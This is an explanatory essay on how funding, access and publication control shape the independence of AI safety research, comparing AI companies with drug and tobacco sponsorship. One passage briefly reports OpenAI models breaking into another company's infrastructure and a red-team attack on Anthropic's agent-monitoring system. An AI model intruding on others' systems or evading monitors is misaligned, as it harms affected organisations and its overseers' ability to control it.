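# How institutional structure shapes the independence of AI safety research

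## What independence means and where AI safety research is done

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it. The harms range from chatbots giving out dangerous instructions to AI agents acting against their developers' intentions. Most of the work now concerns the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable of these models and are known in the field as frontier AI companies. They employ many of the researchers who look for dangers in their models, and they decide how much everyone else may see. How much the public can rely on the research therefore depends partly on who has power over the researchers.

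Some AI safety researchers look for ways to make models safe, such as better training, tools for reading a model's internal workings, and systems that monitor what AI agents do. Others judge whether a particular company's models are safe.

Who develops a safety method has fairly little effect on how far it can be trusted, because other researchers can try it on their own models and a company that sells AI usually wants it to work. Commercial pressure has more effect on which methods researchers study. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) sorts 80 papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI since January 2022 into nine approaches and considers the companies' incentives to pursue each one. The gaps it identifies include multi-agent safety, which deals with risks from AI systems interacting, and safety by design, which seeks systems whose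 good behaviour can be formally proved.

A company can far more easily suppress a verdict on its own model, because the test relies on data, logs and access that the company holds, and no outsider can simply run it again. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. Companies also have a motive to use that control. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) spoke of "business incentives to give impression that the models they are producing are extremely robust".

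### Control over four steps

A researcher is independent if no interested party can stop them from choosing their questions and methods, reaching findings and publishing them, or punish them for doing so. The interested party is usually a company, but a ministry or a donor can also have a stake in the findings.

Other fields have much the same list. The *Bonn Declaration on Freedom of Scientific Research* (2020), from the Ministerial Conference on the European Research Area, includes the right to define questions, choose theories, gather evidence by sound methods and publish the results. It also says researchers should be able to express their opinions without suffering for it in the system where they work.

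*Sponsorship, authorship and accountability* (Davidoff et al., 2001), a statement by medical journal editors, described drug trials whose investigators had little say in the design, no access to the raw data and a limited part in interpreting it. Sponsors could prevent unfavourable results from being published. Investigators accepted these terms because they knew the sponsor would otherwise find someone else who would. The editors announced that they would not publish a study if its sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. They also warned that government sponsors may censor results that contradict current policy. In 2026 their committee added that research agreements should expressly give authors access to the supporting data (ICMJE, 2026). Without that access, even researchers who are free to publish anything don't control their method, because the sponsor decides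 which data they see.

### Impartiality, expertise and appearances

Impartiality is a quality of the researcher's own judgement, while independence concerns the power that other people hold. Auditors tend to treat the two together. The US federal auditing standards, in *Independence* from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal government's auditor, count "independence of mind" as half of the concept and list an auditor's own political or ideological convictions among the threats to it. GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* adds that the office's analysts must attest to their independence biweekly. Separating impartiality from independence is still practical, because a contract can remove a company's veto over a report but can't remove a researcher's convictions.

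Expertise also does not make anyone independent. A company's safety team may know a model better than any outsider and still need permission to describe it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that outside assessments can supplement a company's expertise and add "methodological independence". A second team using a different method does catch mistakes, but the term does not specify who may block that team's report.

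*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing AI agents, rates who controls the auditor separately from which components the auditor shares with the system under audit. The control scale starts at self-review and moves up through a second team in the same reporting line, then a separate organisation that the audited company pays. Most outside audits of algorithms today fall in that last grade. The top grade is an auditor whom someone other than the audited company appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access. Shared components have their own scale because an auditor who relies on the same underlying AI model as the audited system will probably share its blind spots, even if the auditor scores well on control.

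GAO defines the appearance of independence as the absence of circumstances that would make a reasonable and informed outsider doubt the auditor. Appearances can mislead in either direction. An evaluator with its own name and offices may have signed a contract that lets the company it evaluates approve its report. A researcher who owns shares in an AI company has a conflict of interest (a tie that could sway judgement, whether or not it does) but may still be free to publish a damning result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on frontier AI hold equity in the companies, and proposes public registers of conflicts and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the firms they audit.

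### Two test cases

The definition above may seem harsh, because it counts an honest researcher at an AI company as not independent if the company has the right to block any paper, even if the company has never used that right.

In the republican tradition of political philosophy, freedom means not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains. The standard example is a slave whose well-meaning master leaves him alone. If freedom were merely the absence of interference, this slave would be largely free, and he would become freer as he learned to stay on the master's good side. Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to develop the view, rejects that conclusion and locates freedom in the laws and institutions that restrain the master. Similarly, a company researcher who learns which topics pass review easily may face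 less interference but is no better protected from the company's power.

Critics of the republican view reply that it merely restates, more obscurely, the idea of being secure against interference. They ask what anyone has lost if the company really never will block a paper. In research, an unused veto still matters for at least two reasons. The first is that companies change their minds. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalls being "relatively well-insulated" from commercial concerns in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. The same article reports that OpenAI and DeepMind tightened restrictions on what their staff could publish from around 2022. The second is that a veto can discourage researchers from starting a project. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that researchers who expect trouble with clearance ask themselves why they should spend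 time on the project at all. That is a single anonymous account and cannot show how often this happens. But a count of blocked papers leaves out papers that nobody wrote, so the fact that a company has blocked none is weak evidence that its researchers are free.

Some powers over a text fall short of a veto. On one republican account, power stops being arbitrary once rules known to everyone reliably control it. The medical editors accepted that a sponsor might hold a manuscript for 30 to 60 days to file patents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an AI company a narrowly defined right to remove sensitive information from an evaluator's report. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether the cuts affected the conclusions. Independence is a matter of degree, and arrangements like these reduce it a little without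 letting the company suppress a finding.

Suppose a researcher has secure funding and a fixed belief that advanced AI must turn on its makers, or that it never could. This researcher is fully independent, since nobody can block the work, but all of it may be wrong. Only criticism and replication by people who disagree will help, and these are harder to get in a community as close-knit as AI safety. By contrast, the honest company researcher's papers may each be sound, but the published record as a whole may still mislead because of what is missing from it.

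### The four settings

AI safety researchers work in four kinds of institution, which differ in who pays them and who can dismiss them.

| Setting | Examples | Who pays | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | The company | Its managers |
| University | Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley; Kempner Institute at Harvard | The university and outside grants | The university, within the limits of tenure |
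| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Taxpayers | The parent department or agency |
| Independent institute | METR; Redwood Research; Alignment Research Center | Mostly donors | The institute's leadership and board |

In a company, the same party pays the researcher, owns the model and reviews the paper. Company research also influences other scientists the most. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared five AI companies with six leading American universities. The companies published fewer papers on generative AI, but they dominated citations in safety and reliability, and a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1 percent.

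Tenure is the strongest protection a researcher can have in any of the four settings, but most people in a university laboratory don't have it. A university can end a postdoctoral researcher's employment by letting the contract expire, without having to dismiss them. The European Parliament (2024) said that job insecurity limits freedom of research for the thousands of researchers on fixed-term contracts and project grants.

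Government institutes have no product to sell, but states have interests of their own. Ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the network was until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has refocused on the science of measurement. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

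An independent institute answers to no company or ministry, but its donors can decline to renew their funding. The best-known example is METR, a nonprofit that tests whether developers might lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It has taken no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But it accepts substantial free use of the companies' models and needs their cooperation to examine unreleased ones. Some critics think this reliance rules out independence, and *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a campaigner at the advocacy group ControlAI, flatly denies that evaluation organisations are independent of the companies.

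These settings have also begun to overlap. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's infrastructure, but Charnock and colleagues report that they could not query the model involved. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Another institution pays these evaluators, but they depend on the host company for everything they see.

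### How the field came to sit outside universities

Academics laid the foundations of modern AI, but organised work on its dangers began outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, introduced the subject to the academic literature in 2003 with the thought experiment of an AI that single-mindedly makes paperclips. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimates that in 2014 MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute still did almost all the work, on a combined $1.75 million. In 2016, more than 50 organisations had explicit safety programmes, which together cost perhaps $6.6 million.

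The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded CHAI at Berkeley in 2016. This established AI safety research at a leading university, but few other departments followed. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that most academics regarded the field as "very fringe" until quite recently. DeepMind and OpenAI were more welcoming and offered better resources and time to do research.

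The cost of AI models then shut universities out of much of the work. Less than a decade ago, a researcher could train a language model on a handful of specialised chips, but by 2025 a frontier model needed more than 100,000. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that industry produced 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024. It also reports that the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone. Researchers followed the computing resources into industry. MIT Sloan puts the share of new AI PhDs who join private companies at roughly 70 percent, up from 20 percent two decades earlier.

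Some researchers wanted neither a company's control over their work nor a university's pace. Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center both started in 2021, and METR later grew out of the Alignment Research Center. Donors worried about AI paid for much of this expansion. The British and American governments began setting up their AI safety institutes in 2023. Universities have since become more interested in the subject, and many students now enter the field, but the companies still hold the models.

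### Five channels of pressure

GAO's examples of undue influence on auditors include restricted funds, interference with what they examine, authority to overrule a report and threats to replace whoever wrote it. AI safety researchers face similar pressures through money, access, publication, employment and selection. Funders can reward work they like and let other grants lapse. Companies can decide which outsiders see a model, how much of it they see and for how long. Anyone who can delay, cut or stop a paper has the final say over its publication. Researchers who work for a company, or hope to later, depend on its favour for a salary or a job. Selection happens earlier, when funders and employers choose which people and questions enter the field. It is the hardest of the five to fit within the definition of independence, because every researcher chosen may be free of the other four pressures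 while the field as a whole still leans towards the funders and employers who chose them.

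## How funding can tilt a science without dishonest scientists

Medical researchers have measured the influence of research sponsors more thoroughly than anyone else, because medicine produces thousands of similar trials and most reports name the funder. Studies funded by an interested party tend to favor that party, a pattern known as the funding effect. It can arise without fraud, and even without any researcher changing their mind.

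### The size of the funding effect

The largest summary is a Cochrane systematic review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), which gathered 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. These papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). For example, if 60 percent of other studies found that a product worked, about 76 percent of company-sponsored studies would. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate in quality for efficacy and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harms, too few to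 show whether sponsorship mattered.

Careless research does not explain the gap. Company studies did about as well as others on most standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assign patients to treatments, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. Cochrane's reviewers inferred an industry bias that the standard checks do not detect.

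Tobacco provides a more extreme example. As Bero recounts in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. They recorded each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, and whether its author had ties to the tobacco industry. Only the industry ties predicted whether an article would conclude that passive smoking is harmless. Bero gives the difference as about 90 times, but this is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If nine in ten industry-linked authors and one in ten others had called passive smoking harmless, the odds would be 9 to 1 and 1 to 9, a ratio of 81, although the first group would be only nine times as likely to say so. Reviews of artificially sweetened drinks show the same pattern, though the numbers are much smaller. In *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk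 of Bias*, three of four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of 23 without industry sponsorship.

Correlations like these cannot show why funding and results go together. The tobacco industry may have changed its authors' minds, or hired people who already doubted the danger. Drug companies may mainly fund trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. An average over thousands of trials also does not show which ones are wrong.

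Not every field shows the effect. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgical research, of which five found a link with sponsorship and six did not. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between company involvement and the size of treatment effects in cardiovascular trials, but only 12 percent of those trials had no industry funding, so the comparison was weak.

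### Do sponsors just have better products?

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that psychiatric drugs looked substantially more effective in trials paid for by their own manufacturers. Different sponsors often pay for trials of exactly the same drugs, so she could compare a drug's results against the same rivals with and without its manufacturer's funding. Because the drugs were the same, the difference can't be explained by companies mostly paying to test good drugs.

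One of Oostrom's examples, reported by ScienceBlog, is the antidepressant Effexor, which its seller, Wyeth, compared with Prozac over 15 years. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded alone, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Three trials are too few to settle much about Effexor, but Oostrom's initial analysis covered 509 published trials. The quality of the drugs cannot explain her result, because the trials she compared tested the same drugs.

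The trials' observable features did not explain it either, but publication bias, the tendency for unwelcome results to stay unpublished, was important. Oostrom suggests that pre-registration, publicly announcing a trial before its results are known, may reduce the problem.

Sponsors can also influence a study in other ways. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reports that Lisa Bero, the Cochrane review's senior author, and her colleagues list the framing of the question, the design, the conduct of the study, the analysis and the "spin" in the conclusions. The choice of comparison is easy to overlook. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which the control group in most industry-funded trials received a placebo, another drug from the same company or the same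 drug at a different dose. Even a flawless trial of this kind may not show doctors whether the drug is better than its competitors.

Analysts also have to decide how strong a result must be before they count it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers at Meta, Facebook's owner, used a lenient threshold for statistical significance when they measured benefits to users' well-being. Collaborations that looked for harmful effects on the 2020 US election applied a stricter correction. In one of them, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6 percent drop in votes for Donald Trump, but the result was not statistically significant after the correction. Researchers can defend either standard, but using the lenient one for benefits and the strict one for harms favours the company.

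### Choosing the questions

Sponsors can also influence a field before anyone designs a study, by choosing which questions to fund. Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 articles on corporate influence over research agendas. In 19 of them, industry tended to favour research on things it could sell (University of Sydney, 2018). Food companies, for example, typically fund studies of single nutrients rather than whole diets, because they can market products that contain the nutrient, according to Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*. Fabbri and colleagues also analysed projects sponsored by the food industry and found that 40 percent dealt with lack of exercise and 10 percent with highly processed food. Exercise matters to health, so each of these projects may have been worth doing, but together they draw attention away from food.

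Scholars disagree about whether company money has skewed what universities study overall. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out that much of the evidence on both sides comes from asking researchers, who may not notice what has influenced their choice of topic. The ten studies in Fabbri's review that relied on surveys and interviews have this weakness. Another seven used companies' internal documents, which record what the sponsors were trying to do.

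Lawsuits have made the tobacco industry's documents the richest collection of this kind. In the early 1950s, evidence that smoking causes lung cancer was mounting. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how the public relations executive John W. Hill persuaded the heads of the largest American tobacco companies that they would do better to support science than to shun it. In 1954 they set up the body that became the Council for Tobacco Research. Its stated purpose was to fund independent research into whether smoking causes cancer.

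Much of the council looked independent. It had an advisory board of respected scientists and paid for serious work. According to *When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry*, it boasted of having supported Baruj Benacerraf's Nobel-winning research in immunology. Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues (1991) surveyed the scientists it funded in *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe about the hazards* and found that the vast majority thought smoking causes serious and often fatal disease. Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes* puts the share who strongly believed that smoking causes most lung-cancer deaths at 93 percent.

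The companies still benefited, because they could present the question as open as long as the council was investigating it. *Tobacco industry scientific advisors* (Warner, 1991) quotes industry documents about a strategy of creating doubt, which included paying for research into "gaps in knowledge".

From 1966, Bero writes, industry lawyers also bypassed the scientists and made many of the council's funding decisions themselves. Between 1972 and 1991, the council awarded at least $14.6 million to "special projects". In a 1978 memo, an industry lawyer explained that some of these were meant to find scientists who might testify for the companies. That total is less than the $18 million that Time reports the council was spending each year around 1991, so the special projects were probably a small part of its work.

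The Center for Indoor Air Research, a later body founded by three tobacco companies in 1988, tended to fund different questions through its two review tracks. From 1989 to 1993 it gave $11.2 million to projects reviewed by its scientific advisers, and 70 percent of these projects studied indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Another $4.0 million went to projects reviewed by a board of tobacco executives. Almost two-thirds of those concerned second-hand smoke, the subject on which the companies most needed favourable data. Congressional investigators found altered and fabricated data in one of the centre's studies, but the research on other pollutants needed no misconduct to be useful to the companies.

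According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, a legal settlement dissolved both bodies in 1998, and a 2006 court ruling barred American tobacco companies from re-creating them. Each body had its own name and a panel of real scientists, but these did not give the scientists control over the rest of the budget or over what the companies told the public about the research.

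### Industrial selection

The tobacco companies set out to mislead, but Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that industry can bias a field with much less effort by funding researchers whose methods already suit it. They call this industrial selection.

Their main example is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Irregular heartbeats come before most heart attacks, so many cardiologists expected the drugs to save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients died, which took years and cost a lot. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the quicker method. Researchers who used it published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. By the mid-1980s, even some scientists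 without company money had adopted it. In 1989, a large randomised trial that counted deaths found that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth held the same views before and after he began working with industry, and several company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies did not need to corrupt anyone.

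They then built a computer model to find out whether selection alone could mislead a field. It works as follows:

1. Twenty researchers compare a drug with no treatment. Patients truly do better without the drug, recovering 50 percent of the time rather than 45.
2. Each researcher has a slightly different way of measuring success, so the drug looks better in some laboratories than in others.
3. In each round, researchers test whichever option they think is better, share their results and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Funding has no effect on what they believe.
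4. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin.
5. Now and then a researcher leaves. The newcomer who takes the place copies an existing researcher's method, and is more likely to copy one who runs many trials.

The community was less likely to settle on the right answer when the company funded research, and even less likely when the company spent more. If all the researchers used the same method, the company had nobody to select, so its money made no difference. Varied methods caused errors even without the company's money, so funding amplified an existing weakness.

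Selection can work quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10 out of 100 laboratories use a method that favours a company's product, and the company's money doubles their output. Those ten then produce 20 studies for every 90 from the rest. If the next generation copies methods in proportion to output, 20 in 110 newcomers, or 18 percent, will use the favourable method. The odds of using it double in each generation, so the share rises to 64 percent after four generations.

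| Generation | Share using the favourable method, if funding doubles output | Share if further grants raise output to triple |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 25% |
| 2 | 31% | 50% |
| 3 | 47% | 75% |
| 4 | 64% | 90% |

Nobody in this example has changed their mind. The speed of the shift depends heavily on how much the funding raises output. If it raised output by only 10 percent, reaching 64 percent would take about 29 generations. The arithmetic would be the same if the funder were a ministry or a charitable donor with a preferred method.

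Public funding can make the bias worse, as the table's last column illustrates. Public funders tend to support productive researchers, and some researchers are productive because a company is paying them. In Holman and Bruner's model, an agency that rewarded total output increased the bias, while one that ignored company-funded trials when it judged applicants made the field considerably more accurate. Many company-funded researchers in the heart-drug case also held grants from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency.

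One possible defence of the companies is that they simply choose the best laboratories. The Cochrane review gives this some support, since it found that company studies were as well conducted as others by most standard measures. But the heart-drug case shows that companies can also select against rigour. After Winkle noticed that the drugs might have deadly side effects, he began to study them much more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. This is one scientist's experience in a case that became famous because it ended in disaster, so it does not show how often companies do this.

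The model also leaves out a safeguard, because its researchers never check their methods against a more reliable measure. The cardiologists eventually did, by looking at deaths. This let their field correct itself, although it took most of a decade. In a field without such a clear test, a favoured method could last much longer.

### Sharing only the convenient results

A company can also mislead the public without funding any research, by passing on real findings from independent scientists but leaving out the inconvenient ones. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) studied this strategy in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*. In 1954 the tobacco industry's new research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research.

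In their model, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that is slightly better. Policy makers do no experiments, start out sceptical of the new treatment, and learn from a few of the scientists. A propagandist reads everything the scientists produce and forwards to the policy makers only the results in which the new treatment happened to do badly. In many runs the scientists reached the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite, although every result they had seen was real.

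Weatherall and colleagues summarise the contest in an equation:

*B*(next round) = *Y*ₚ × *Y*ₛ × *B*(this round)

Here *B* is a policy maker's confidence in the better treatment. *Y*ₛ is the average effect of hearing from scientists, which is always above 1, and *Y*ₚ is the average effect of the propagandist, which is always below 1. If their product is less than 1, confidence falls with each round, so a long scientific debate helps the propagandist.

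Small studies are more likely to produce misleading results that a propagandist can use. If the new treatment works 55 percent of the time, about 26 percent of ten-patient studies will show it succeeding in fewer than half their patients, by chance. With 100 patients the figure is about 13 percent, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1 percent. A propagandist who runs studies should therefore run many tiny ones and publish only the misleading results. But publicizing other scientists' misleading results is often more effective, especially in a large field with a hard question, and it costs less and carries less risk of exposure.

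Selection and selective sharing also strengthen each other, because funding a favorable line of research produces more favorable results to share. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. The companies could then point to asbestos whenever someone blamed cigarettes.

The policy makers in the model take each result at face value and may count the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist became less effective but the overall pattern remained. Real officials may also learn to discount a source with an obvious interest, although this is harder when the source is a respected scientist.

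Policy makers in the model did better when they listened to more scientists. They often did worse when scientists were added to the field but each policy maker still listened to the same number, because the propagandist then had more stray results to choose from. Weatherall and colleagues recommend that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or that scientists combine their small studies before publishing. Combining studies gives the same protection without bringing the researchers into one organisation.

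## How AI companies shape their own safety research

The tobacco companies worked through outside scientists, but AI companies employ many safety researchers themselves. Several people in a company can each stop a safety project before anyone outside hears of it. Research leaders decide whether a team exists to do the work, executives allocate the computing power, other departments may read the draft, and managers decide whether the researcher keeps their job.

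### What gets studied

Published papers are the best evidence of which topics survive. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Strauss and colleagues used a keyword search and then an AI model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which another model sorted into eight categories by title and abstract. They split the credit for joint papers, so a company with half the authors got credit for half a paper. They also searched the full collection for words connected with particular risks, such as "disinformation" or "persuasive".

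Safety research made up 16 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 12 percent of the universities'. But the companies concentrated on testing and on alignment, which means training models to behave as people intend, and most of this work dealt with models before release. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers touched on the high-risk subjects in the keyword search. None dealt with addiction to chatbots or emotional attachment to them.

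The gap between 4 and 6 percent is small, but the individual subjects vary much more:

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
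| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| *All generative AI papers* | *3,578* | *1,527* | *2.3* |

Companies came closest to the universities on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, flaws that annoy paying customers. They fell furthest behind on misinformation, which mostly harms other people. Commercial incentives would produce this pattern, but other causes might too. For example, universities' medical and business schools could account for their lead in medicine and finance. Several of the counts are also too small to support strong conclusions.

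The method has other limits. Keyword searches miss papers that use different terms, and Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website. They also left out system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, although these contain many test results. Since universities also wrote little about the high-risk subjects, commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues also point to outsiders' lack of data on how people use AI products, and to a school of thought that sees the main danger in the model itself.

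Managers can also redirect existing researchers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former engineer who said that people hired before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". TechBriefly (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders refused or cut funding requests from researchers who worked on projects other than language models. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that the company remains committed to long-term research and that putting research into use makes the science more rigorous. Neither complaint is specifically about safety, but safety researchers answer to the same managers.

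### Computing power and the teams that use it

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Less than a year later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that.

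OpenAI set each team's computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budget meetings. Kahn's sources said leaders routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests for more. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

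The promise was also vague. One source said the team never learned whether to expect 5 percent a year or almost everything in the fourth year. And because the promise covered only the computers OpenAI had secured by July 2023, it would amount to a smaller share of the company's computing power as the company grew. If that power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 10 percent of the total after one year and about 1 percent after four.

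Superalignment published some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. Five sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon had to take him back. Ilya Sutskever, who led Superalignment with Jan Leike, had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start. On either account, the team's share depended on whether a senior executive could argue successfully for more.

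Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work should rely more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. Many researchers would agree with them on scientific grounds, though the change also brought safety work closer to OpenAI's next product.

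Other reorganisations are harder to interpret. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. In February 2026 the company closed its Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web describes as Superalignment's successor. However, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created the team to promote the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Its seven members moved to other teams, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". The closure is therefore weak evidence about technical safety research at OpenAI.

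In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

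When a company closes a safety team, its members may continue the same research, but they lose a leader who has their own budget and can argue for the work when it competes with a product. Moving safety staff into the main research group may also put them closer to important decisions, however, and organisation charts alone can't show which effect is larger.

### Who reads the draft

The best-known dispute over a company's review of AI research was at Google in 2020. In December of that year, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race or gender. Managers had also told some authors to write positively about Google's technology.

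The same month, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job after a disagreement over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Managers had told her to withdraw it or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google said it accepted her resignation. She says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant work. Gebru and her co-authors published it in 2021, and it became one of the most cited papers on the subject.

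DeepMind's newer rules have more to do with competitors. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, according to the passage reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and that the new policies would preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. In a later interview with Albergotti (2026), *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, its co-founder Demis Hassabis called the loss of openness across the industry "a shame" but understandable under commercial pressure.

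Medical editors allow a sponsor to delay publication by 30 to 60 days to file patents. A six-month delay to protect a valuable technique is similar, but at least three times as long. Suppressing unfavourable results is more serious, because it would create the same publication bias that made drugs look better in trials paid for by their manufacturers. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to former DeepMind researchers, the company held back work showing that Google's own models performed worse.

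The researchers also said that DeepMind held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Google would seem to gain from publishing that work, so protecting its own products can't be the only motive.

Outsiders do not know how much DeepMind withholds, because they have no list of the papers and these accounts come from a few people. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* records a steep fall in DeepMind's published work on generative AI between 2023 and 2024. But output also fell at Microsoft and three of the six universities, and DeepMind was at the time assigning more staff to Gemini, Google's main AI model.

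Former OpenAI staff describe pressure from the people who manage the company's image. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of human-level AI. He said the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not comment. TechBriefly reports that the economist Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025, wrote to colleagues about a "growing tension" between rigorous analysis and informal promotion of the company. Kokotajlo worked on safety and Cunningham on economics, so the complaints came from more than one team.

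### Contracts and resignations

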